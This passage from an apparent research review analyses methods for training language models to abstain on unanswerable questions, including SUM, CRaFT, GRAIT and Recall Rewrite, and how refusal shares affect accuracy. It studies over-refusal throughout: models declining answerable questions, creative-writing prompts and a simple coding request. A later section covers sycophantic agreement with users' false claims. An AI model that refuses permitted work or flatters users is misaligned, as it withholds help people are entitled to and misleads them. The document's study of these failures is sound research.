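| MATH-500, correct | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.43 → 0.40 |
| OlympiadBench, correct | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Minerva, correct | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
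| AMC23, correct | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

Three of the models learned to refuse most of the unanswerable questions. Average accuracy on the five answerable tests fell by 2.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, 3.6 for its instruction-tuned version, 2.2 for the small mathematics model and 2.0 for Llama. The paper lists Llama's change on GSM8K as −0.01, but the score fell from 0.83 to 0.79, a drop of 0.04.

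These losses are relative to the same reinforcement learning without SUM, so they don't show whether the model ended up better or worse at mathematics than before any training.

The largest falls were on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Song and colleagues averaged eight runs, which reduces the randomness in the answers but doesn't broaden the test. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 10 points on AMC23 but refused only 1% of SUM's unanswerable problems and 4% of UMWP's. It probably refused few answerable problems too, so over-refusal is a poor explanation for its loss. Chance or less practice on answerable problems could have produced similar falls in the other models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's five-point fall on GSM8K is stronger evidence of damage, because it amounts to about 66 problems.

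The paper doesn't report how often the models refused answerable problems, so it's unclear whether any lost accuracy came from over-refusal or from worse answers. Qwen2.5-7B still solved 88% of GSM8K, so it can't have refused more than 12% of those problems, but it refused 81% of the unanswerable word problems in UMWP. It must have learned to distinguish many unanswerable problems from ordinary ones.

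There is no similar limit for factual questions. Song and colleagues take the high refusal rates on SelfAware as evidence that models trained only on mathematics learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they didn't test answerable factual questions, so a model that refuses 99% of the unanswerable ones might have good judgement or might refuse almost any question that isn't mathematics.

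The SUM test in this study has 246 unanswerable problems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a SUM test set with 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems, so scores from the two papers may not be comparable. The larger set can be used to measure both correct abstention and over-refusal.

### Larger shares

A share of 1% had little effect on any model. The table below shows the results for larger shares. The 10% column averages the final scores above, and the other figures come from Song and colleagues' approximate descriptions of the training curves.

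| Model | Refusal at 1% | Refusal at 10% | Refusal at 50% | Accuracy at lower shares | Accuracy at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | below 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.55 at 0% | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.1–0.2 | 0.91 | above 0.8 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.50–0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.49 at 1–30% | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.2–0.25 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.36 at 0% | 0.25 |

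When half the training questions were unanswerable, Llama lost 11 points, or nearly a third of its correct answers, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 10 points. Raising the share above 30% brought Qwen2.5-7B little benefit, because its refusal rate had already levelled off at 0.95. The evidence on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is unclear, since Song and colleagues describe its accuracy as relatively stable in one part of the paper and noticeably lower at high shares in another.

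Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B changed most sharply. It refused about as often when 10% of the training questions were unanswerable as when 1% were, but at 30% its refusal rate reached 0.9, with little loss of accuracy. An ideal classifier would also become more cautious as the share rose, but reinforcement learning faces a further obstacle because it can only reward refusals that the model produces. At a share of 10%, each training step contains about 102 unanswerable problems. If the model refuses 1% of them, only about one response per step earns a reward for refusing. At 30%, about three would, and each reward makes later refusals more likely. A small increase in the share could therefore start a rapid rise in refusals.

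Training length also matters. The two instruction-tuned models often reached a high refusal rate within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. The small mathematics model might have learned to refuse at a share of 10% if training had continued beyond 200 steps. Song and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so their results can't rule this out.

### Fewer answerable questions

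Song and colleagues kept every run the same length and replaced some answerable problems with unanswerable ones. A model trained on 204,800 answerable problems, counting repeats, when there were no unanswerable ones, and on 102,400 when the unanswerable share was 50%. Part of the lost accuracy may therefore come from training on half as many answerable problems.

The training curves could provide a rough check on whether the loss comes from seeing fewer answerable problems. After 100 steps, the model trained without SUM had seen as many of these as the 50% model saw in its whole run. If its accuracy at that point was similar to the 50% model's final accuracy, the smaller number of answerable problems would be enough to explain the loss. If the 50% model was much worse, the unanswerable problems themselves would be the more likely cause. A more careful experiment would use the same answerable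 problems in every run and vary the number of unanswerable ones, although the runs would then differ in length.

*Listen, Think, and Understand* (2023) reports a small test of removing unanswerable questions without replacing them. Its model answers questions about audio recordings, and about 6.5% of its training questions had no answer in the recording's written description. When the researchers removed these questions, the model's refusal rate on similar test questions fell from 69.3% to 51.9%, while its two average scores on closed-ended audio tasks changed little, from 50.3 to 50.0 and from 14.4 to 14.3. Including the unanswerable questions therefore improved abstention with no measurable loss on those tasks. But they were a small share of the training questions, and some of the "unanswerable" test questions may have had an answer in the audio itself.

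### Abstention and newly learned facts

Abstention training also did only modest harm in Zheng, Shao and colleagues' *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026). The researchers invented events set in the 2030s, such as natural disasters, and used DPO to teach models facts about them, with a correct answer as the preferred response. To discourage made-up details, they added pairs in which abstention was the preferred response to questions about unfamiliar events or overly specific details, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane.

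In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 150 new facts, Zheng and colleagues varied the share of unanswerable questions paired with abstentions from 10% to 50% of the training data, in steps of 10 percentage points. They left out TULU-3, the general instruction data in their full method. As the share rose, abstention increased by nearly 53% and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 6.2%.

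The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but the test sizes suggest percentage points. The accuracy test had 353 questions, and 22 out of 353 is 6.2%. The other abstention scores for 150 facts, such as 82.86% and 2.86%, are all multiples of 1/70, and 37 out of 70 is 52.9%. If these are percentage points, the model correctly abstained on 37 more questions out of 70 and gave 22 fewer correct answers out of 353.

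The accuracy loss is smaller than the losses of 10 and 11 points in Song and colleagues' study, though the lowest shares in the two studies differ. One reason may be that DPO also used needless abstentions as rejected responses, which directly discouraged over-refusal, whereas Song and colleagues' reward scored over-refusal no lower than a wrong answer. The paper doesn't specify whether the amount of answerable data stayed fixed. The experiment measured accuracy on newly taught facts about disasters, so it doesn't show how the share affected mathematics, coding or writing.

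### Whether one ratio works elsewhere

The same share can have very different effects under different training methods. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia and answer questions that require several facts. They compared SFT, reinforcement learning straight from the instruction-tuned model, and reinforcement learning after SFT on 5,000 examples of search and reasoning. The share is the percentage of examples that end in a refusal for SFT, and the percentage of unanswerable questions for reinforcement learning. Each cell below gives the percentage of test questions that the model refused, followed by the percentage it answered correctly.

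| Share | SFT | Reinforcement learning alone | Reinforcement learning after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 / 53.0 | 0.5 / 47.2 | 0.2 / 54.4 |
| 10% | 10.9 / 52.5 | 6.0 / 48.3 | 0.1 / 54.5 |
| 20% | 13.1 / 51.2 | 29.3 / 42.5 | 0.4 / 55.1 |
| 30% | 10.7 / 50.5 | 52.2 / 30.5 | 1.8 / 55.7 |

When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model refused more than half of the test questions after reinforcement learning alone, but fewer than 2% if SFT came first. A plausible explanation is that the model almost never refused after SFT on successful searches. Reinforcement learning used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same question. If none of the responses to an unanswerable question is a refusal, they all score 0 and provide no training signal. If a model refuses 0.2% of the time and gives eight responses per question, about 98% of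 unanswerable questions would have no refusal to reward.

With reinforcement learning alone, the model also lost more correct answers for each wrong answer avoided as the share of unanswerable questions rose beyond 10%. Going from 10% to 20% cut wrong answers from 45.7% of the test to 28.2%, while correct answers fell by 5.8 points, or about one correct answer lost for every three wrong answers avoided. Going from 20% to 30% cut wrong answers by another 10.9 points but correct answers by 12.0. A developer who tested only a 10% share would have missed this, because correct answers rose slightly at that share.

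In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to answer banking questions from retrieved documents. They tried training data with 10% to 30% unanswerable questions, in steps of two percentage points, and judged 22% the best. Above 26%, the model answered far fewer of the questions it should have answered.

The paper reports that refusals make up 22% of the training mixture, but they are 17,795 of the 98,648 examples, or 18%. The 22% figure matches the ratio of refusals to answerable examples. Training had two stages, and all the refusals came in the second, where they made up 46% of the data. Training in a single stage with 22% refusals would therefore be quite different from the paper's method.

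The share is similarly ambiguous in Zheng and colleagues' work. In their full method, abstention pairs make up 40% of the data about invented events but 20% once they add the general data. The order of training also matters, which a single percentage for the whole dataset doesn't reflect. When they alternated between event data and general data at every training step, the model abstained on only 2.86% to 10% of the questions it should have declined. When they did all the event training first, followed by TULU-3, it abstained on at least 70%.

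The number of unknown questions in a dataset depends on the model. If one model gets 6,000 of 10,000 trivia questions right and another gets 8,000 right, the refusal share is 40% for the first and 20% for the second. The trainer can set the ratio by discarding some questions. Zhu and colleagues do this in CRaFT, using a 1:4 ratio between the two kinds of example. But then the share no longer reflects how often the model would be wrong.

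The share of unanswerable questions in real use is also hard to know. Published datasets offer little guidance because their shares depend mostly on how researchers built them. Wen and colleagues list 1.3% for CoQA and 20% for QuAC, two collections of conversational questions, and 50% for MuSiQue, whose creators made questions unanswerable by removing supporting paragraphs. An ideal classifier trained on MuSiQue's share and used on questions with CoQA's would overestimate the odds that a question is unanswerable by a factor of about 76. It would therefore abstain on any question with more than about a 1.3% chance of being unanswerable. A developer can estimate the real share by labelling a random sample of users' questions, then test several training shares on that sample, counting both invented answers and good answers withheld.

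## Choosing which questions get the answer "I don't know"

Two training sets with the same share of refusals can do very different amounts of damage. In *GRAIT*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 5,000 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, with four refusals for every answer. They changed only how they picked the known questions, meaning those where the model gave the correct option a probability of at least one half.

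| Known questions in the training set | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the model knew best | 50.4% | 6.9% | 42.7% |
| A random selection | 61.4% | 20.5% | 18.1% |
| Those the model barely knew | 64.0% | 25.3% | 10.7% |

The starting model answered 66.8% of questions correctly. Training on the best-known questions lowered this by 16.4 points, compared with 2.8 points for the barely known ones, but it also prevented far more wrong answers. A plausible explanation is that the answered examples teach the model how sure it has to be before answering, so if they are all easy, it learns to decline anything harder.

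### Static and dynamic conflict

In the earlier paper that introduced CRaFT, Zhu and colleagues blame over-refusal on conflicts between the labels and the model's knowledge. *Static conflict* arises when the trainer gives opposite labels to questions that the model represents in almost the same way. For example, if a model can name the location of one airline's headquarters but not another's, the trainer labels the first question "Jakarta" and the second "I don't know".

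To measure static conflict, the researchers take the model's internal representation $r$ of each question from its last hidden layer. For every refusal question $i$, they find the most similar known question $j$, and count a conflict if the cosine similarity is above a threshold such as 0.97:

$$\text{conflict rate} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{idk}}|}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{idk}}} \mathbf{1}\left(\max_{j \in D_{\text{known}}} \cos(r_i, r_j) > 0.97\right).$$

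Here $D_{\text{idk}}$ is the set of refusal questions and $D_{\text{known}}$ is the set of known ones. The conflict rate fell when the researchers also used the model's certainty to choose questions. But a lower conflict rate need not mean less over-refusal, and the results in the table above suggest the opposite. The model trained on barely known questions declined the least, even though those questions should be the hardest to tell apart from unknown ones. The GRAIT paper's explanation is that similar questions with opposite labels weaken the model's ability to learn refusal at all.

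*Dynamic conflict* arises when the model becomes able to answer a question during training, but its target answer is still "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions it already answered well. Among the 5,175 MMLU questions with a correctness score below 0.5, the score rose on 3,571, or 69%. On TriviaQA, it rose on 5,034 of 42,457, or 12%.

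The MMLU figure probably overstates the problem. Correctness on MMLU is the probability the model gives to the right option, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 counts even though the model still gets the question wrong. If training moved these probabilities up and down at random, about half of them would rise. On TriviaQA, correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, so some of the rises there are due to chance.

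### How CRaFT chooses its examples

CRaFT tries to remove both kinds of conflict before the real training starts.

1. The trainer puts every question to the starting model and records its correctness and certainty. On MMLU, certainty is $\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$ over the four options, which is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and lowest when it spreads it evenly. On TriviaQA, certainty is the average similarity between the ten sampled answers.
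2. The trainer fine-tunes a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers correctly with near certainty, then measures correctness again. Zhu and colleagues call this trial "rehearsal training", though it is not a form of replay.
3. Questions at or above a correctness threshold become candidates for keeping their answers. Questions below it become candidates for refusal only if their correctness fell in the trial. The trainer discards the rest.
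4. The trainer keeps the known questions with the highest certainty and the refusal candidates with the lowest, and replaces the answers to the refusal candidates with "I don't know".
5. The trainer discards the trial copy and fine-tunes the starting model on the selected questions.

If a model answers "Music" to the DuBridge question ten times out of ten, CRaFT is unlikely to train it to refuse, because the model is certain of its wrong answer. The rule in step 3 excludes the question anyway, since a correctness of zero cannot fall. Taken literally, that rule limits the TriviaQA refusals to questions the model sometimes gets right, which seems a poor way to avoid over-refusal.

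The MMLU numbers don't quite fit the procedure either. With a threshold of 0.5, at most 1,604 of the 5,175 low-scoring questions would remain after the trial, but a set of 5,000 questions with four refusals per answer needs 4,000 refusals. The experiment must have used a different threshold or fewer refusals, and using fewer refusals would make the comparison with other methods less controlled.

### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

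Zhu and colleagues judge the results by a single number, the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS). Let $c_0$ and $w_0$ be the shares of questions that the starting model gets right and wrong, and let $c$ and $w$ be the same shares after training. The paper defines THS geometrically, as a ratio of two cross products:

$$\text{THS} = \frac{c\,w_0 - w\,c_0}{w_0} = c - \frac{c_0}{w_0}\,w.$$

A wrong answer therefore lowers the score by as much as $c_0/w_0$ correct answers raise it. The starting model and a model that refuses everything both score zero. So does a model that declines questions at random, because its numbers of correct and wrong answers fall in the same proportion.

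For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, $c_0/w_0 = 66.8/33.1 \approx 2.02$. The simpler method, which labels questions by correctness alone, gets 63.9% right and 21.6% wrong, so its score is $63.9 - 2.02 \times 21.6 \approx 20.3$. CRaFT gets 53.3% right and 9.6% wrong, so its score is $53.3 - 2.02 \times 9.6 \approx 33.9$. The published scores, 20.4 and 34.0, differ slightly because of rounding.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU | Correct | Wrong | Declined | THS |
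|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Starting model with permission to abstain | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 15.6 |
| Control trained without refusals | 69.5% | 30.5% | 0% | 8.0 |
| Labels based on correctness alone | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 20.4 |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 34.0 |

CRaFT gives 12.0 points fewer wrong answers than the simpler method, but also 10.6 points fewer correct ones. It is the better choice if preventing a wrong answer is worth more than about 0.88 of a correct answer. THS sets this value at 2.02.

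The weight given to a wrong answer also changes from test to test, for reasons unrelated to the harm of a mistake. For the same model, a wrong answer cancels out 4.1 correct answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but only 0.7 on Natural Questions. THS is therefore a reasonable test of whether refusals are better than random, but a developer who knows how harmful mistakes are should set the weight by that harm instead.

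### Whether CRaFT reduces over-refusal

The paper claims that CRaFT reduces over-refusal, but in seven of Zhu and colleagues' eight comparisons with the simpler method (two models on four test sets), models trained with CRaFT declined more questions and answered fewer correctly. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with CRaFT declined 20% of the questions it used to get right, compared with 4% for the simpler method, assuming that training turned no right answers wrong or wrong answers right.

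CRaFT chooses its refusals better than chance. If the simpler method's model declined more questions at random until its errors fell to CRaFT's 9.6%, it would get about 28% right, compared with CRaFT's 53.3%. CRaFT's model also gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the starting model does when allowed to abstain. But the researchers did not make the simpler method equally cautious, for instance by raising its correctness threshold, so their results can't show which method over-refuses less at the same level of correct abstention.

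It is also unclear how much the trial training helps. Without it, CRaFT scored 27.2 on MMLU with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With trials on 200, 500, 1,000 and 1,629 questions, it scored 27.7, 28.4, 34.0 and 31.2. The headline result is the best of these four, but all four beat the simpler method's 20.4. On ARC-Challenge, which the training did not cover, the version without a trial scored 13.9, and two of the four trial sizes did no better. With Llama-2-7b-chat, leaving out the trial slightly improved the score on both multiple-choice tests.

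### How much damage comes from fine-tuning itself

Training with CRaFT on TriviaQA reduced the number of correct answers much more than training with it on MMLU, but refusals may not be the only cause. Zhu and colleagues also trained a control model on randomly chosen questions with their original answers and no refusals. It got fewer questions right on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions than the starting model did.

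The researchers trained the control with an ordinary prompt but tested it with one that tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. The table below has a row for the starting model with each prompt. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of wrong answers.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, ordinary prompt | 66.8 / 33.2 | 40.3 / 59.7 |
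| Starting model, permission to abstain | 53.9 / 20.8 | 31.1 / 38.6 |
| Control, permission to abstain | 55.0 / 38.1 | 21.0 / 48.5 |
| CRaFT, permission to abstain | 43.5 / 10.9 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

Compared with the ordinary prompt, the control appears to lose 11.8 points on TriviaQA. With the prompt held fixed, it gains 1.1 points, but only because it declines much less often, and its wrong answers nearly double. Training on answers alone removed much of the abstention that the prompt used to produce.

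Natural Questions gives clearer evidence of damage, because the control and the starting model attempted almost the same share of questions with the same prompt (69.5% and 69.7%). The starting model got 45% of its attempts right, and the control got 30%. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell by 10.1 points for the control and 12.1 for CRaFT, so much of the harm on questions from outside the training set may have little to do with refusals.

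The GRAIT study repeated the control with LoRA. The control models refused no TriviaQA questions, so their scores are easier to compare with those of the starting models under the ordinary prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 66.8% to 60.0% correct. R-Tuning, also with LoRA, reached 56.6%, so about two thirds of its 10.2-point loss also appeared in the control. Llama-2-7b-chat, however, rose slightly in the control, from 54.0% to 55.5%. The study's control result for Llama 3 on Natural Questions is identical to the CRaFT paper's despite the different training method, so it was probably copied from there.

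These subtractions are only rough. The control was trained on answers outside its knowledge, which can itself do harm, whereas the refusal methods replaced most of those answers with refusals. The CRaFT evaluation also marks a response to an open question correct if it contains any accepted answer. A model that has learned to reply in two words has fewer chances to include one, so its score can fall without any loss of knowledge.

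The control improved from 66.8% to 69.5% on MMLU, so CRaFT's loss on that benchmark can't be a general effect of fine-tuning on exam questions. Measured against the control, the loss is 16.2 points.

### Choosing examples by their gradients

GRAIT selects refusal examples by estimating how training on each one would affect the model. The gradient of an example's loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also lowers the loss on the other.

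Let $g(x)$ be the gradient for refusing question $x$, and let $\bar g_{\text{unknown}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{known}}$ be its averages over unknown and known questions. GRAIT keeps the unknown questions with the highest values of

$$I_{\text{ref}}(x) = \langle g(x), \bar g_{\text{unknown}} \rangle,$$

since these should do most to teach refusal of unknown questions in general. It then weights each refusal in proportion to $e^{I_{\text{sta}}(x)/0.05}$, where

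$$I_{\text{sta}}(x) = \langle g(x), \bar g_{\text{unknown}} - \bar g_{\text{known}} \rangle.$$

GRAIT gives a higher weight to examples that encourage refusal of unknown questions more than refusal of known ones. For the answered examples, it takes the questions with the highest correctness.

A refusal example that teaches the model to decline questions it can't answer usually also teaches it to decline ones it can. Across the refusal examples, the influence on unknown questions and the influence on known questions had a correlation of 0.886. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their method can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it.

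GRAIT's best result was with Llama-2-7b-chat on ARC-Challenge, where it got 55.2% of questions right and 26.5% wrong. CRaFT got 54.7% right and 35.9% wrong, and the starting model got 53.9% right and 46.0% wrong, so GRAIT prevented many mistakes with no visible loss of correct answers. In the other seven comparisons, GRAIT gave fewer correct and fewer wrong answers than CRaFT. On MMLU with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GRAIT's Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS) was 36.4.

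The gradients may contribute little to that score. With gradient-based refusals and a random selection of known questions, GRAIT scored 20.0, about the same as R-Tuning's 20.4. Most of the improvement on MMLU therefore seems to come from answering only the best-known questions, which can be chosen without gradients. The weighting raised correct answers by 0.3 to 1.7 points in all eight comparisons and changed wrong answers only slightly.

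### Removing unknown claims from ordinary answers

A long answer can mix facts the model has learned with facts it hasn't, so a trainer doesn't have to choose between keeping the whole answer and replacing it with a refusal. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) edit the answers in OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers, so that they rely only on knowledge the model already has. This method, which they call knowledge-aligned SFT, starts from a base model that has not yet learned to follow instructions, so they measure damage against the same base model trained on the original answers.

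In the Recall Rewrite method, a separate helper model splits each answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. The helper model then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed about a fifth of the factual claims and turned 302 of 3,467 answers into refusals.

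Becker and colleagues tested the trained models by asking them for biographies of 500 people. The last column is an estimate based on the number and percentage of supported claims.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | about 9,000 |
| Filtered by the model's confidence (UNIT-cut) | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | about 6,100 |
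| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | about 2,000 |

UNIT-cut, an earlier method by Wu and colleagues, removes claims that the model assigns a low probability. It cut false claims by about a third and kept almost all the true ones. Recall Rewrite prevented many more false claims but lost half the true ones. Recall Rewrite's factuality score of 76.4, against 34.1 for the original answers, is misleading because every refusal counts as fully correct.

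Most of the biography refusals were reasonable. The model trained on the original answers attempted 248 of the 252 biographies, and in 224 of them, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. On a broader test covering 500 people, places and things, Recall Rewrite's model refused 55 times, including 8 cases where the other model was mostly right. One of those 8 was the blood thinner Lovenox, about which all 21 of the other model's claims had support.

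Over-refusal also increased on UnknownBench, which contains equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that Recall Rewrite raised the refusal rate on answerable questions from about 12% to 23% in one part of the benchmark, 12% to 27% in another, and 24% to 47% in the third. A 4-billion-parameter model may not know the answers to some of these questions, so not every refusal is necessarily a mistake.

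Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the answers while keeping 1,777 answers and 302 refusals in every training set. The model refused 214 of the 500 biographies when all the factual claims in the answers were known, 13 when half were known, and 4 when none were. As in the MMLU experiment, how far the refusals spread depended largely on the answered examples.

### What happens to other skills

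Becker and colleagues also measured general capabilities, which the CRaFT and GRAIT studies did not. Recall Rewrite gave a higher score than training on the original answers on the coding test HumanEval+ (84.3% vs. 83.8%), but lower scores on GSM8K (81.3% vs. 83.6%) and the instruction-following test IFEval (54.3% vs. 57.5%).

The researchers traced the fall on IFEval to 30 refusals among its 541 prompts. Most were on creative-writing tasks, which shows over-refusal outside factual questions. On the remaining prompts, the two models scored 56.3% and 56.5%. The extra mistakes on GSM8K involved no refusals and looked like ordinary reasoning errors. Becker and colleagues attribute them to variation between training runs.

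Bad labels may have contributed to the refusals. In 7 of the 302 refusals in the training data, the pipeline had removed no claims, and in 114 it had removed at most a quarter of the factual claims. One request was for Python code to generate Tribonacci numbers. The pipeline marked only one claim as doubtful, about how to number the sequence, but the helper model replaced the whole program with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information". Code appeared in 31% of the original answers that became refusals but in 14% of the others. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding a refusal when no claim has been removed.

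### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting the same examples

Another way to choose examples is to search an ordinary instruction dataset for those that most affect abstention. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* does this with influence functions, which it uses to estimate how a small change in a training example's weight would change the probability of an abstaining response to 300 held-out questions, most of which have no known answer or a false premise. Unlike GRAIT's scores, these estimates account for the curvature of the training loss, so they reflect how easily the weights can move in each direction.

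The researchers ranked 64,000 examples by their predicted effect on abstention and took 1,600 from either end. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their responses with refusals drawn from 80 different wordings, and retrained each model from its base version. Deleting and upweighting had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, while replacing responses consistently increased abstention. Each cell below shows recall first and precision second.

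| Model | Original data | 1,600 random examples rewritten | "Strengthening" examples rewritten | "Weakening" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 / 66.3 | 38.5 / 66.3 | 43.0 / 63.1 | 49.0 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 / 74.6 | 47.6 / 67.2 | 56.1 / 69.4 | 63.2 / 63.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 / 72.5 | 47.5 / 72.3 | 62.8 / 66.0 | 49.3 / 71.7 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 / 77.0 | 50.2 / 72.7 | 59.7 / 70.7 | 63.3 / 67.7 |

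All the rewritten sets contain the same number of new refusals, only 2.5% of the data. For OLMo2-7B, putting them on random examples raised recall by 3.3 points, while putting them on the "weakening" examples raised it by 16.4. But in each model, even the rewriting that raised recall most changed accuracy in deciding when to abstain by no more than about 0.6 points, so needless abstentions must have grown about as much as correct ones.

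The general tests covered only OLMo2-1B. Its GSM8K score fell from 38.7% to 36.2% with influential examples rewritten as refusals, and to 35.5% on average with random ones. Replacing the responses with sentences agreeing to help also lowered the score, to between 36.1% and 37.1%, so the refusals probably did not cause the drop. It may come from losing 1,600 useful responses or from chance. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, stayed within 0.2 points of the original.

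A ranking made with OLMo2-1B also worked better than random selection in the three other models. This is useful because influence scores take a lot of compute for large models. Reusing a small model's ranking is less likely to work for unknown questions, since small and large models have different gaps in knowledge.

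## Mixing in ordinary instruction data

A set of trivia questions contains no code, stories or conversations, however carefully the trainer chooses which questions get a refusal. Adding more answerable questions doesn't fill this gap. *Abstain-R1*, for example, starts with SFT on about one answerable question for every unanswerable one. This balance affects how readily the model answers questions, but it doesn't give the model more practice at other tasks.

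Ordinary instruction data consists of requests people might make of an assistant, paired with full responses. A response might be a long explanation, a program, a table in a requested format or a reply late in a conversation. These examples make the training loss depend on skills that aren't needed to produce a target like "Jakarta". They also show the model many requests that don't call for a refusal, which could reduce over-refusal outside factual questions, such as the refusals of creative-writing prompts in Becker and colleagues' study.

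### The mixed loss

Let $D_{\text{abs}}$ be the abstention data, including both answers and refusals, and let $D_{\text{gen}}$ be the ordinary instruction data. If $\ell_\theta(x)$ is the SFT loss on example $x$, averaged over its target tokens, the mixed loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{abs}}}\big[\ell_\theta(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{gen}}}\big[\ell_\theta(x)\big].$$

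The mixing weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and at 0 the model trains on abstention data alone. Trainers usually set it indirectly, by shuffling $n$ abstention examples together with $m$ ordinary ones, which gives $\lambda = m/(n+m)$.

This holds only if every example counts equally. Some training code averages the loss over all the target tokens in a batch instead, so long responses count for more. If the average target has $T_{\text{abs}}$ tokens in one set and $T_{\text{gen}}$ in the other, the weight becomes

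$$\lambda = \frac{m\,T_{\text{gen}}}{n\,T_{\text{abs}} + m\,T_{\text{gen}}}.$$

If a mixture has equal numbers of abstention and ordinary examples, with 10 tokens per abstention target and 300 per ordinary response, the ordinary responses supply 97% of the target tokens, so $\lambda$ is 97%, not 50%. Two trainers could therefore use the same "half and half" mixture and get very different amounts of abstention.

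### Adding data or replacing it

Suppose an abstention dataset has 10,000 examples, 4,000 of them refusals, and the trainer wants ordinary instructions to make up half the training data. If the total stays at 10,000, the instructions replace half the abstention data, which leaves 2,000 refusals. If the trainer instead adds 10,000 instructions, all 4,000 refusals remain but training takes twice as long.

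Researchers can replace some refusal examples with ordinary instruction data or add that data to the full set, but either choice makes the result harder to interpret. If the model keeps its coding ability after replacement, that may be because it saw fewer refusals. If the data was added, the extra training might have changed the model.

The share of refusals in the whole dataset falls from 40% to 20% either way. A language model may not cleanly separate coding requests from trivia questions, so it could learn that refusals are rare everywhere. An ideal classifier wouldn't be affected, because adding coding requests doesn't change how often a trivia question ends in a refusal.

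### An early test on sycophancy

In 2023, Wei and colleagues trained four of Google's Flan-PaLM models, ranging from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, on a 5:1 mixture of synthetic claims and earlier instruction data. After 1,000 training steps, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions with no correct answer.

The researchers also tried mixtures with between 16% and 100% synthetic data. When the user endorsed a false sum, 16% was enough to change the larger models' behaviour, and higher shares made little difference until no instruction data remained. On opinion questions, sycophancy fell most as the synthetic share rose from 66% to 83% and then to 100%. The 5:1 ratio was therefore a compromise between the two tests. Both tests measure sycophancy, so they don't show which ratio best protects other skills.

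Wei and colleagues ran general benchmarks before and after training on the 5:1 mixture. As a control, they also continued ordinary instruction tuning for 1,000 steps without synthetic data. The table gives the range of changes across models, or the largest fall where the paper gives no range.

| Test | After sycophancy training | After more instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, with worked examples | −1.6% to +0.6% | −3.6% to +0.7% |
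| The same tests, with step-by-step reasoning | −1.5% to +3.1% | falls of up to 4.7% |
| MMLU, without examples | −1.2% to +0.1% | falls of up to 1.6% |

Ordinary instruction tuning alone lowered the scores at least as much as the sycophancy training did, so a fall of 1.6% is weak evidence of harm. But Wei and colleagues report no general benchmark results for models trained only on synthetic data, so the losses might have been just as small without any instruction data. MMLU also uses the same multiple-choice format as the synthetic prompts, and none of these tests covers long-form writing.

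The mixture didn't prevent every side effect either. The 8-billion-parameter model began to agree with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect this happened because the model was too small to judge the claims.

### Adding TULU-3 to abstention data

Zheng and colleagues compare their full method with a version that omits ordinary data. Their models learn invented events first from synthetic news articles and then from preference pairs. For 542 new facts, the full method uses 28,044 event pairs, about 11,200 of which favour abstention, and adds 28,000 pairs from TULU-3, a collection of ordinary requests with preferred and rejected responses.

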